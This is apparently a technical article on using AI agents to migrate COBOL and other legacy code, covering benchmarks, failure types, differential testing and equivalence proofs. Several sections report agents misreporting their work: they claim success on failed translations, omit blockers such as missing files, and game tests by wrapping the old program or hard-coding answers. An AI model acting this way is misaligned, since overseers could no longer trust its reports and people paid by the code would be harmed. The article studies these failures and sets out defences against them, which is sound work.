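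Commercial substitutes also have gaps. The payment test requires restarting a job after a hard kill, which Micro Focus' *JCL and VSE Support (Known Issues)* says users can't do. Oracle marks some mainframe script settings as "not supported" or "not relevant" in its batch software. IBM sells an environment for developing mainframe programs on other hardware, but its terms rule out pre-production, stress and performance testing. A team can find most coding mistakes in these environments, but it should rehearse crashes, locking and full-volume runs on the systems it will use in production, and run the old version on a real mainframe for comparison.

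### When speed changes the result

Many batch jobs have to finish within a batch window, the hours at night when little else is using the data. Suppose a bank's job handles 10 million accounts and starts at 10 p.m. The COBOL version takes half a millisecond per account and finishes at about 11:23 p.m. The Java version fetches each account over a network, takes 2.5 milliseconds, and finishes at about 4:57 a.m. If the bank has to send the payment file by 4 a.m., people don't get their wages that morning, although every amount is correct. A failed overnight run at the British bank RBS had a similar effect on customers in 2012. In a test with 10,000 accounts, the new version takes 25 seconds instead of 5, a difference few people would worry about.

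The slower job also runs past midnight for the first time. If the program looks up the date separately for each account, it puts the next day's date on about 7.1 million accounts. A faster program can cause errors too. If the old job always finished after another bank's file had arrived, nobody needed to program the next job to wait for that file. After the speedup, the next job may start before the file arrives and read yesterday's instead.

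Utilities have similar problems in control and metering software, much of it in C or Fortran. Suppose a C program controls a valve by adding the current pressure error to a running total on every pass. On the old computer a pass takes 100 milliseconds. If the translation takes 20 milliseconds, it adds the error five times as often, and the valve may open too far before the pressure responds. Both versions give identical outputs for the same list of readings, so differential testing on recorded data would not reveal the problem.

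A meter program might take a power reading every 15 minutes and multiply each one by a quarter of an hour to calculate energy use. If the rewritten version does a minute of other work after each reading and then waits 15 minutes, it takes 90 readings a day instead of 96. A customer who uses a steady 2 kilowatts then gets a bill for 45 kilowatt-hours a day instead of 48.

Some C programs also use an empty counting loop to give a relay time to close. A modern compiler or an AI agent may remove the loop because it calculates nothing. Engineers need to write down every interval, delay and deadline as a requirement, then measure the new program's timing with the real equipment or a simulator that responds at the same speed. Old Fortran has a problem similar to the WORKING-STORAGE one, because many compilers kept a routine's variables between calls even when the programmer hadn't asked them to.

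## How often AI agents get translations wrong, and whether they say so

Code translated by AI agents could omit a deduction, pay someone twice or misread a record. It is harder to establish how often such errors occur, because published scores for AI translation vary widely. In October 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97.9% on one test of COBOL translation and 65% on a broader test of program translation.

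### The scores from October 2026

The higher figure comes from OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published on October 19. In its test, a model translates an existing COBOL program into another language and must preserve the program's behavior. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, lists the target languages as C++, Java, Kotlin, Python and Rust, and quotes OpenAI's scoring rule. OpenAI checks each translation with tests the model never sees. The output must match the original program's byte for byte, and if one test fails, the whole translation counts as a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 86.6% of the time with little reasoning and 97.9% with more.

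The extra reasoning cut failures from 13.4% to 2.1%. More reasoning usually costs more, so a manager who lowers the reasoning setting to save money could get about six times as many broken programs from the same model.

Even the successful 97.9% may include hidden behavior changes, because OpenAI compares only observable outputs on a limited set of tests.

The lower figure comes from *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. In the first part, the model translates 30 open-source command-line programs, each written in one of five modern languages, into the other four, which makes 120 translations. In the second, it translates 10 COBOL systems into Java. Some of these systems are open-source and others were built for the benchmark. They use record files, batch jobs, terminal screens and stored data.

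The model works offline with the original program and submits new code, which Vals AI runs against hidden tests. Each command-line program has roughly 100 to 400 tests. The score is the average share of tests passed. On October 29, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.83%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.17% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.74%. GPT-6.1 Sol was fifth with 65.12%.

Vals AI doesn't list the COBOL scores separately, but anyone can work them out. The command-line programs have three times the weight of the COBOL systems, so

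COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × command-line score

For some of the models, this gives:

| Model | Overall | Command-line programs | COBOL (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8% | 69.8% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.1% | 63.5% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1% | 60.1% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.6% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 30.6% | 17.4% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.1% | 1.5% | 60% |

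In the COBOL column, 26 of the 30 models with the highest overall scores get between 68% and 70%, and apart from rounding, none of the 79 models listed gets above 70%. Most likely, the better models pass every test for seven of the ten systems and score nothing on the other three. A fault in the tests or the grading seems at least as likely a cause as those three systems being very hard, because a model that passes only 1.5% of the command-line tests still gets 60% on COBOL, while the strongest models all stop at the same point.

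Vals AI has since replaced this version with version 1.1, which revises the tests and runs the models in a different agent program, Pi. The old COBOL score is therefore weak evidence that current models get 30% of a COBOL program's behavior wrong.

A third measurement shows that a translation can compile and still be wrong. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small specialist model and tested it on short programming exercises. When it translated COBOL into Java, 97.9% of the results compiled, but only 83.91% were correct. (OpenAI's much stricter test also produced 97.9%, by coincidence.) So about 14 of every 100 translations compiled but gave wrong answers, even though the exercises had none of the record files, job scripts or databases of a real system. The model is far weaker than those of late 2026, so the rate is out of date.

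The specialist model did much worse from Java to COBOL than in the other direction, with 34.93% correct, and general-purpose models got almost nothing right. Models have had much less COBOL than Java to learn from. They are quickly getting better at writing COBOL, though. OpenAI tests whether models can build a database engine from scratch in 20 languages, and Miranda reports that the success rate in COBOL rose from 10.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.1% with GPT-6 Astra.

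### Why one model can score 98% and 65%

OpenAI's score for GPT-6.1 Sol is much higher than Vals AI's, even though OpenAI's scoring rule is stricter. If a translated program passes 299 of 300 tests, Vals AI gives it 99.7% and OpenAI gives it zero.

The programs and their tests probably explain most of the difference. Vals AI's command-line programs are working tools with many features, and a few hundred tests can cover a lot of them. The reasoning setting and the agent program around the model may also contribute to the gap. OpenAI also designed the test on which its model did so well. The 97.9% could still be correct, but an organization with a large, untidy system shouldn't assume it will get the same rate.

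The average share of tests passed can also mislead someone who has to put a program into service, because a benefits agency can't use a payment program that only partly works. On the command-line programs, GPT-6 Astra averages 67.5% and Claude Fable 5 averages 60.1%. Astra passes at least half the tests on 89 of the 120 translations, and Fable 5 does so on 73. But according to Vals AI's analysis, only Fable 5 fully reproduced any of the programs, and it did so in 6 of 120 cases. Vals AI wrote that analysis before Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon took the top two places, so the finding may not hold for the newest models.

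Some failures come from errors in the benchmark. OpenAI describes a coding task whose instructions showed one space at the start of a line, while the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. If a model must pass every test, one such test makes the task impossible for every model, but if the score is an average across tests, it lowers the score only slightly.

Vals AI also rates the new command-line code for readability, documentation, structure and style, but doesn't count this rating in the main score. The models that pass the most tests don't always write the cleanest code, so readability is a poor guide for a reviewer judging whether a Java program pays the right amounts.

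### What the mistakes look like

A success rate doesn't show whether a failed translation crashes on the first day or underpays people for a year. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, April 2026) gives the best account of the mistakes themselves. It tested agents on hundreds of tasks in old languages, 46% of them in COBOL. The agents had to repair programs, add features or translate code, and hidden tests checked the results. Twelve combinations of model and agent solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks. The success rate for adding features was about half the rate for repairing bugs, and the rate for translation was about half that for adding features. Translation from COBOL to Java, Rust or C++ rarely worked.

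Models have improved since then. GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% on Factory's benchmark, near the top of its results page, *Legacy Bench* (2026). On Vals AI's benchmark, the same model scores 35%, half the October leaders' score. Factory also sells an agent, Droid, which beat the model makers' own agents in all four direct comparisons. It led by only 0.6 to 3.1 points, so Factory's interest in Droid winning hardly affects the overall result.

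The kinds of mistakes will probably change more slowly than the success rates. Tchourakov and colleagues found five, starting with the most common:

1. One calculation is wrong in code that is otherwise nearly correct, and the error spreads to the values that depend on it.
2. The agent handles the ordinary cases and leaves out some of the unusual ones. One program recognized five of the seven special codes it had to read.
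3. The logic is right but the format is wrong, such as a whole number where the next system expects fixed decimals.
4. The output is a byte short or lacks its final line break, and the next system rejects it.
5. The agent misreads the specification and builds something consistent but different.

Missing bytes are fairly safe, because someone looks into a rejected file the same night. The first two kinds of error are more common and more dangerous, because the next system accepts the output. In one payroll task, the agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125, which also made the totals wrong. The program still passed 24 of 29 tests. Vals AI's scoring would count that as 83%, although an employee with that deduction would lose $150 every payday.

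The agent had no error message to react to. A Java program that crashes prints a list of the steps that led to the crash, and agents in the study used these messages well, which is why they did best at repairing Java. A COBOL program with a wrong digit runs and prints a plausible number. Translating the program into Java only partly solves this, because the agent gets a message if the new program crashes, but a wrong deduction produces no error message in either language.

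### From one program to a whole system

Organizations replace whole systems, and a system can have hundreds of programs. If each translation has a probability p of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n programs are correct is

p^n

For a system of 100 programs, this gives:

| Success rate per program | Chance that all 100 are correct | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
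| 86.6% | Less than one in a million | 13.4 |
| 97.9% | 12% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

The first two rows use OpenAI's results. Even if each program has a 99% chance of being translated correctly, nearly two out of three 100-program systems would contain at least one wrong program. For a 90% chance of an error-free system, the failure rate can be no higher than about one program in a thousand, or one in ten thousand for a system of 1,000 programs. Success rates multiply in the same way across the paragraphs within a single program.

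Real errors aren't independent, because one model tends to repeat its misunderstandings. Suppose it has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a rounding rule that affects 21 of the 100 programs, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The average is still 2.1 wrong programs per system, but 90% of systems have no errors and the other 10% have 21 each. Repeated errors are easier to deal with, since finding one gives the team a pattern to search for. The calculation also leaves out mismatches between programs, such as when one writes a record that another reads differently.

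Translation can still be worthwhile when 97.9% of programs come out correct, because repairing about two programs in a hundred is manageable if somebody knows which ones are wrong.

### Reports of success

An agent usually won't identify its own errors. In *Legacy-Bench*, the agents compiled their code, ran it, looked at the output and declared success. Tchourakov and colleagues report that in 97% of the failures, the agent treated the task as solved.

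If that figure holds for the best combination in the study, which solved 42.5% of the tasks, then out of 1,000 tasks it would solve 425, fail 575, and report about 558 of the failures as solved. If it also reported every real success, the team would receive about 983 reports of success, of which 43% would be true. That is barely above the 42.5% success rate across all tasks, so a report of success would add almost no information about whether a task was solved.

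Most of a better model's reports of success are true, but they are no better at identifying the failures. At OpenAI's 97.9% success rate, about 13 programs in a 600-program system would be wrong. If the agent still didn't admit to 97% of its failures, it would admit to fewer than one of the 13 on average. The 97% figure comes from models of early 2026, and newer models may recognize more of their own errors. But most of these failures give the agent no sign that anything is wrong, and a more capable model has the same problem when its only evidence is passing tests.

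### Passing the tests without translating the program

An agent can also pass tests in ways that defeat their purpose. It can write a Java program that runs the old COBOL program in the background and returns its output. The Java program passes every comparison, but the organization still depends on the code it paid to replace. The agent can also put the expected answers into the new program. If the tests contain 300 payments, a program with a table of the 300 correct amounts passes them all but fails on any other payment.

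Before scoring submissions, Vals AI runs a separate checker that gives zero to any that wrap the original program, copy reference material or hard-code the expected outputs. The checker also confirms that the code is in the requested language. Hidden tests help too, since an agent can't easily hard-code answers it has never seen.

Many real projects have weaker protection than this. The agent normally sees the tests it has to pass. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark for moving projects from Java 8 to Java 17, warns that test gaming can make this kind of measurement unreliable and argues for tests that cover much of the code. If a project's tests cover only a third of the code, an agent can break or delete most of the rest and still pass.

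Two precautions take little effort. The team can withhold some tests from the agent and run them only at the end. It can also build and run the finished Java program on a clean machine with no COBOL software or network connection, where the program will fail if it secretly calls the old COBOL one.

### Obstacles the agent leaves out

Agents sometimes meet a clear sign of trouble and don't report it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models, released in November 2026, more often failed in two tests to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which documents the models' safety tests, covers this under "Blocker Deception". In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already listed related tests for deception in coding and for conduct with a broken search tool.

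*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that the two models otherwise performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. So this was a specific regression in models that had improved in other ways. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline doesn't give the basis of the comparison. A doubling from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%.

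The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was in a test. If a model reports obstacles more carefully when it recognizes a test, the tests will understate how often it omits them in ordinary work. Nobody has shown that this happens in code translation, but the measured rate could be too low for this reason.

When a file is missing from a COBOL migration, it is often a copybook, a shared file that usually defines the layout of a record. Suppose an agent is translating a benefits program without the copybook for the pension record. The COBOL program can't compile without that file, but the Java version can, because the agent can make up a layout based on how the program uses the fields. In the real record, the code K, which cancels the pension reduction, is in position 38. The agent guesses position 39, which is always blank. It then creates a test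 file with K in position 39, so the Java program passes the test but would never cancel the reduction when run on real records.

Every test passes, but in production the program never finds a K, and the 1,200 people protected by the 1996 settlement start losing about $300 a month each. The agent's report doesn't mention the missing copybook, so a reviewer sees only passing tests and a tidy Java class with sensible field names. If the report had mentioned it, somebody could have found the file in ten minutes.

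Mechanical Orchard's *Mainframe modernization is a verification problem* describes a closely similar case from actual AI output. The company sells modernization work and chose an example that suits it, but the details are specific. The COBOL looked up account records by an 11-byte key. The AI's version read the file as a plain series of fixed-length blocks and wrote negative numbers with a minus sign instead of in the mainframe's format. The model had invented test files that matched both assumptions, so the tests passed. Mechanical Orchard says real account data would crash the program. A crash would at least reveal the error, but a guess that is wrong by one position may not cause one.

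A single missing copybook can also cause errors in many programs. If 40 programs share it and an agent translates them one at a time, the agent may guess the layout 40 times, and its guesses may differ.

### Making the reports more reliable

OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Teams that use the same models through another tool can't count on having those instructions and should write their own. At a minimum, they should ask the agent to list every file it looked for and didn't find, along with every assumption it made instead, and tell it that an unfinished translation with a clear explanation is acceptable.

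It's better still if the team doesn't have to rely on the agent to report missing files. The controlling software can check the agent's files against the parser's list of dependencies and start the job only when they are all there. This would have stopped the agent in the pension example before it wrote any code. The software can also log every command the agent runs, and send the program to a person if the log contains a "file not found" message that the agent left out of its final report.

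The controlling software should run the tests as well. On three *Legacy-Bench* tasks, Google's Gemini CLI agent reported success without compiling and testing its code. Factory's Droid, which requires the agent to compile, run and check its work, caught those errors. The gain is modest because most of the study's failures came from agents that did run their code.

Test data shouldn't come from the agent either. Files from the old system would have exposed both the wrong position for code K and the wrong file format at Mechanical Orchard. These files are easiest to get for batch jobs, which make up 30% to 50% of COBOL migrations according to Cognition (2026), another company that sells coding agents. A batch job has known input and output files, so the agent can keep working until its own output matches.

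Programs that serve customers live are harder to migrate because their results depend on a database that many people are changing at once. In April 2026, Cognition judged that agents could not migrate these programs on their own. Models have improved a lot since then, but an agent still can't check its translation against outputs that nobody recorded. An agent's report of success deserves the least trust for these programs, especially if the agent can also act on the live system.

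## Testing the old and new programs against each other

The old program can supply better evidence than an agent's report of success, because it still produces the results people get today. Differential testing means feeding the same inputs to two programs and comparing their outputs. It needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the right output. In a migration this is usually the old system, so staff don't have to work out the correct payment for each test by hand. They can run these tests before running the two systems side by side on live work, so a mistake at this stage costs nobody any money.

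### Recording a night and replaying it

Take the invented benefits program that pays 900,000 people a month. Just before a run, the team copies the master file, the night's changes and the control tables. Just after it, the team copies the payment file, the updated master file and the return codes. The test then goes like this:

1. Restore the starting data, run the old program again and check that it reproduces its own recorded results.
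2. Restore the same data and run the new program.
3. Match the records by person and compare every field, in the updated master file as well as the payment file.
4. Find the cause of every difference.
5. Repeat the whole comparison after each change to the new program.

If step 1 fails, something outside the recording affects the results, and the team can't judge the new program yet. Matching records by person keeps one missing record from making every later record look wrong. If another program depends on the order of the records, the team has to check it separately.

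Suppose the first comparison finds 3,450 payments that differ:

| Difference in the new payment | People | Cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 lower | 2,600 | The planned correction for people who move county mid-month | Accept and link to the register |
| One cent higher | 520 | The Java rounds where the COBOL drops the fraction | Fix the translation |
| One day later | 310 | The test copy has last year's holiday table | Fix the test data |
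| $50 higher | 20 | The Java leaves out a debt deduction | Fix the translation |

Grouping the differences by pattern keeps the team from overlooking the 20 missing deductions. People will most want to ignore the one-cent differences, but if the team sets the comparison tool to skip anything under a dollar, the tool will stop reporting rounding errors. An exclusion should cover only the differences that its reason explains. Here, it should accept a payment that is exactly $4 lower, and only for someone who changed county that month.

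Some differences come from the test equipment. In their study of a 33,429-line program at American Express, Ferenczi and colleagues logged 69 lasting repairs. Of these, 61 were to the Java and 8 to the runnable copy of the COBOL, the fake outside services or the recording code. They warn that cases that passed before a repair may fail after it. Running all 849 test cases through both programs took about 12 minutes, so there was little reason to rerun only the cases that had failed.

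### What has to stay fixed

Both programs need the same date and time, the same next sequence number and the same replies from outside systems. If the old program numbered its payments from 5,000,001 and the new one starts at 1, every payment will differ. Setting both programs to the same starting number prevents these mismatches. Leaving the number out of the comparison would too, but the test would then miss a translation that gives every payment the number 1.

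Ferenczi and colleagues handle outside calls with a "tape". It lists the program's requests to databases, message queues and other programs, with the reply to each. During a replay, the test software searches forward along the tape for the next matching request and returns its reply. If it finds no match, the test fails. The typical case in the 33,429-line program involved 244 outside calls.

A tape can also hide a mistake. The researchers didn't compare the request details in 44,993 calls. In such a call, a Java program could request the wrong customer's balance, receive the recorded reply for the right customer, and continue normally. The comparison therefore has to include what the program sent as well as what it did with the reply.

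A test with a frozen date covers only that date, so the team should repeat it with the clock set to month ends, leap days and awkward holidays. A single run with the clock set to January 2027 would expose the faulty New Year's Day check that tests using 71 real payment dates had missed.

### Masking personal data without losing the odd cases

Data recorded from a night's processing contains names, Social Security numbers and bank account numbers, which an agency usually can't send to an outside AI company. Staff can replace them with invented values, but doing so carelessly changes what the program does.

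When testers replace personal data, each person needs the same substitute in every file, or the program won't find their records. Blanks have to stay blank and invalid characters have to stay invalid, because the old program may handle both in special ways. Many account numbers end in a check digit that software calculates from the other digits. Random replacements would fail a one-digit check about nine times in ten, so most test cases would end up in the error branch. Dates of birth are even harder to replace, because moving everyone's birthday 100 days earlier makes some 64-year-olds 65, which can change their benefit.

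The team can test the masking by running the old program on both the original and the masked data. The program should take each branch the same number of times and pay the same amounts. But data that passes this test may still identify someone, such as the only 103-year-old in a county with code K. It's safer to keep the full recordings inside the agency and give the agent a smaller masked set. Ferenczi and colleagues avoided the problem by using only generated data, but such data won't contain oddities that the team didn't learn about from the code or the staff.

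### Choosing the test cases

Production records are the obvious place to start, but a random sample of them is poor at finding rare rules. Suppose the program uses a certain branch once in 200,000 cases. The chance that 100,000 random cases all miss it is

(1 − 1/200,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.61

or 61%. Cutting the chance to 5% takes about 600,000 cases. The full monthly file of 900,000 payments would use the branch four or five times on average, so it's better to replay whole files than samples if there's enough computer time.

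Testing can also miss rare errors. If 100,000 random cases show no difference between the programs, the true rate of wrong payments could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. In a monthly run of 900,000 payments, that would affect 27 people. More sampling can lower this limit but not bring it to zero, which is one reason to try to prove that small, critical parts of the old and new programs are equivalent.

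Past records also cover only cases that have already occurred, so testers add boundary values. If the pension reduction applies to other pensions above $600, they try $599.99, $600.00 and $600.01. Ten fields with four test values each give more than a million combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen cases can include every pair of values from any two fields.

Each IF in a program has two outcomes, and branch coverage is the share of these outcomes that at least one test has produced. It's a good way to find untested code but a poor measure of how well the tests check the code they run. Suppose the Java version applies the reduction to pensions of $600 or more instead of only those above $600. Tests with pensions of $500 and $700 cover both outcomes but miss the error, because the two programs differ only at exactly $600.

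Software can generate test cases for the branches that production data doesn't reach. *SEDCoT*, the COBOL-to-C method, uses symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out values that lead down each path. A language model adds more cases, and the method treats the original COBOL program's output as the correct answer for all of them. It also shrinks any input that keeps failing, removing pieces for as long as the failure remains. In one example, the COBOL program prints a result even when the user enters nothing, because two text variables start out equal, and an empty input points to that cause much more clearly than a page of data would.

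### The Locksmith Loop

In their July 2026 paper, Ferenczi and colleagues combine several of these techniques in a method they call the Locksmith Loop. It treats each branch as a locked door and looks for an input that opens it:

1. A rule-based converter turns the COBOL into Java. Another tool makes a runnable copy of the COBOL, with fake files, databases and outside programs, so both versions can run off the mainframe.
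2. Six search methods try different inputs and fake replies, looking for any that reach new branches. They stop when two rounds in a row find nothing new.
3. An AI agent then picks a paragraph that the search couldn't reach and makes the same change to both programs to force a way in. For example, it might override the value that a fake file returns.
4. The test software runs both versions and compares the paragraphs they entered, their outside operations in order, and the final values of their variables.
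5. The change stays only if it reaches new branches and the two versions still agree. The search then starts again from there, until the agent has tried every blocked paragraph.

When the versions disagree, the agent can repair the converter instead of the Java it produced.

| Program | Lines of COBOL | Branches covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C, open-source | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| CBSTM03A, open-source | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
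| Production-like batch program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.90%) |

Testing reached nearly every paragraph in the two open-source programs, and the paper describes their coverage as nearly complete, but 38 branch outcomes in CBSTM03A were still untested. In the production-like program, the search alone reached 110 of the 142 paragraphs, and the forced changes added 25 more.

All 166 test runs of the production-like program matched. This is strong evidence that the two versions behave alike in those situations, and getting them to match exposed errors in the converter. The agent kept making repairs until the versions agreed, so the result doesn't measure how often the translation was wrong. It also doesn't cover the other 35 branch outcomes. Some of the matches come from programs that the agent had altered, so they may reflect situations that no real input produces. The comparison ignores intermediate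 values, and the researchers say it could also miss differences in rounding. They acknowledge that the method alone doesn't justify approving a migration.

### Breaking the translation on purpose

A team can find out what its tests miss by planting mistakes in the new program and seeing whether the tests notice. Ferenczi and colleagues did this with the 33,429-line program after its Java had matched the COBOL in all 849 cases. They made 450 faulty versions, each with one mistake, and the tests caught 214 of them, or 47.6%. Deleted file writes and deleted PERFORMs were easy to catch, but smaller changes often went unnoticed:

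| Planted mistake | In code the tests reached | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Condition reversed | 42 | 39 |
| Comparison operator changed | 43 | 22 |
| AND and OR swapped | 45 | 13 |
| Sign of a packed number changed | 37 | 6 |
| Rounding or precision changed | 35 | 0 |

So a translation could pass all these tests even if all its rounding were wrong. The tests ran the relevant lines, but with values that didn't reveal the change. A 5% increase on a benefit of $100.00 is exactly $5.00, whichever way the program rounds. On $100.10 it is $5.005, so rounding and dropping the fraction give different results. The researchers examined 32 of the mistakes that the tests missed. Six made no difference to the program's behavior, and the other 26 needed input values that no test had supplied, so better boundary values would catch many of them.

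These tests might catch more or less than 47.6% of an AI agent's own mistakes, because the researchers planted 45 mistakes of each kind, while an agent may make some kinds far more often than others. The figure is still the most useful one in the study, and every migration team should measure the same rate for its own tests. The tests covered a respectable 78.1% of this program's branches and 95.7% of its paragraphs, but those figures didn't show that the tests couldn't detect rounding mistakes.

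### IBM's way of grading translations

IBM relied much less on running the code when it built a system to grade its own COBOL-to-Java translator. Froimovich and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that building a test environment for each translated COBOL paragraph takes too much labor, and that when a whole program fails, the result may not show which paragraph is wrong. The tests also need good inputs and a mainframe with the right supporting software. IBM built a way to compile and run both versions on mainframes, but the researchers say it had given the lowest return of all their methods, largely because the translator couldn't yet produce whole programs without errors.

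Most of the grading therefore uses static checks, which examine code without running it. They confirm that the Java has valid syntax, that it reads and writes the same variables as the COBOL, and that each PERFORM has a matching method call. Another check lines up the two programs' database and transaction calls, using an algorithm that biologists also use to compare proteins. These checks are fast and rarely raise false alarms, but they can't detect a wrong calculation. If the Java subtracted all of someone's other pension instead of half, it would still pass because it would use the same variables.

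A language model then rates each translation from 1 to 7. The researchers adjusted its instructions to bring its scores closer to those of human experts. They also gave it sets of three translations of decreasing quality to check that it ranked them correctly. The scale is sensible for comparing two versions of a translator, but it mostly measures how much work a programmer would need to fix the code. A wrong sign can take money from thousands of people, but because it can be fixed in a minute, the translation could still score a 5, for "minor errors". The model is also instructed to ignore TODO comments, which programmers often use to mark code they haven't written yet.

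IBM's reasons make sense for a company that has to grade thousands of paragraphs every time it changes its model. They are much weaker for an agency preparing to put one program into service, because the agency needs a test environment anyway and has years of real inputs. The agency can still use the grades to decide what to test hardest. Paragraphs with ADD statements averaged 5.04 in IBM's results, while those with CALL statements, which run another program, scored 2.

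### When the agent writes its own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can repeat its mistakes in them, as in the example where it guessed the position of code K. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures this effect. The researchers had five models write short programs, kept ones that ran normally but gave some wrong answers, and then had models write tests for them. Tests based only on the task description caught 25% of the faults, while tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. The models were mostly small, and the researchers chose faults that were hard to find, so a current agent would probably catch more.

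*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports another experiment, in which models saw faulty code and wrote tests for it. Only about 3% of the tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. The reasoning models wrote more tests that counted the faulty behavior as correct than the other models, perhaps because they were better at working out what the faulty code does.

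Coverage doesn't expose tests that expect the wrong result. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that such a test passes on the faulty code and covers it, so a team that judges tests by these two measures will count it as a good one. Describing the intended behavior to the model helps a little, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), but people still have to check the expected results. A migration team has an easier option than most programmers, because it can let the agent suggest inputs and run the old program to get the expected results.

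### Why a second model isn't independent enough

A team could instead have a second model write the tests, or have several models translate the program and use the output that most of them agree on. Engineers proposed the same approach for human programmers in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. It works well if the versions fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should then both fail on only one in a million.

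The classic test of that assumption is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defense program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it went on to a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, including two tests on which eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, about 127 tests would have had more than one failure, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026).

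About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but allowed only for an angle of 180 degrees and forgot that it could also be zero. Programs written at different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with the others.

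Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with 48 programs by agents from several companies, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many of these programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few very bad programs, but some groups of three still failed 419 times.

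Other studies also find that voting helps less than it would if models failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected from independent failures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions, which may be closer to benefits rules than geometry is. The vote was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

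Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. A second model is still worth using, because disagreements show the team where to look. But agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement with the old program, because the old program isn't another attempt to interpret the rules.

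### Keeping the answers away from the agent

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. One agent, asked to build a compiler, instead wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

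A migration team should keep its own hidden test cases where the agent has no permission to read them. They should include combinations, such as someone with code K who is also repaying a debt and has just moved county. When a hidden case fails, the agent needs some information about it to fix the fault, so after enough rounds the agent will have seen all the hidden cases. The team should therefore replace each failed case with a new one from the recordings. Before anyone considers using the program on real payments, the team should run a final comparison on a recorded month that the agent has never seen.

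## Proving that two programs agree

Comparing the two programs on a full month of recorded inputs still misses every case that didn't occur that month. A proof can cover all permitted inputs. For a migration, the suitable method is translation validation, which checks each finished translation instead of the translator. Nobody can prove that an AI agent always translates correctly, but it may be possible to prove that a particular new program matches the old one.

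### Searching for an input that gives different results

Translation validation turns both programs into formulas over the same unknown inputs. An assignment becomes an equation, and an IF becomes an expression with one value when its condition is true and another when it is false. The team then gives the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or shows that none exist. The query is:

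Is there an input x in D for which old(x) ≠ new(x)?

D is the set of permitted inputs, such as amounts from zero to ten million, and x includes any stored data that the programs read. An input that satisfies the query is a counterexample, and the team can run both programs on it to see the difference. If no such input exists, the two formulas agree everywhere in D. The solver may also run out of time before it finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

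The October 2026 paper *IRONPROOF*, which describes the COBOL-to-Python translator that flags every GO TO, illustrates the method with a tax calculation. The COBOL program charges 12% on incomes up to 47,150, 22% up to 100,525, 24% up to 191,950 and 32% above that. The Python program has "less than" where the COBOL has "less than or equal to". Tests with incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000 all pass, but the solver, Microsoft's Z3, returns a counterexample, an income of 191,950. The COBOL program charges 24% of it, or 46,068, and the Python program charges 32%, or 61,424, a difference of 15,356.

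The income field can hold ten billion different amounts, and the programs disagree on only three of them. A million random tests would have about a 0.03% chance of including one. The solver doesn't need to try every amount because the results can differ only where one program's condition is true and the other's is false. When one program checks whether income is at most 191,950 and the other checks whether it is less than 191,950, that happens only at exactly 191,950.

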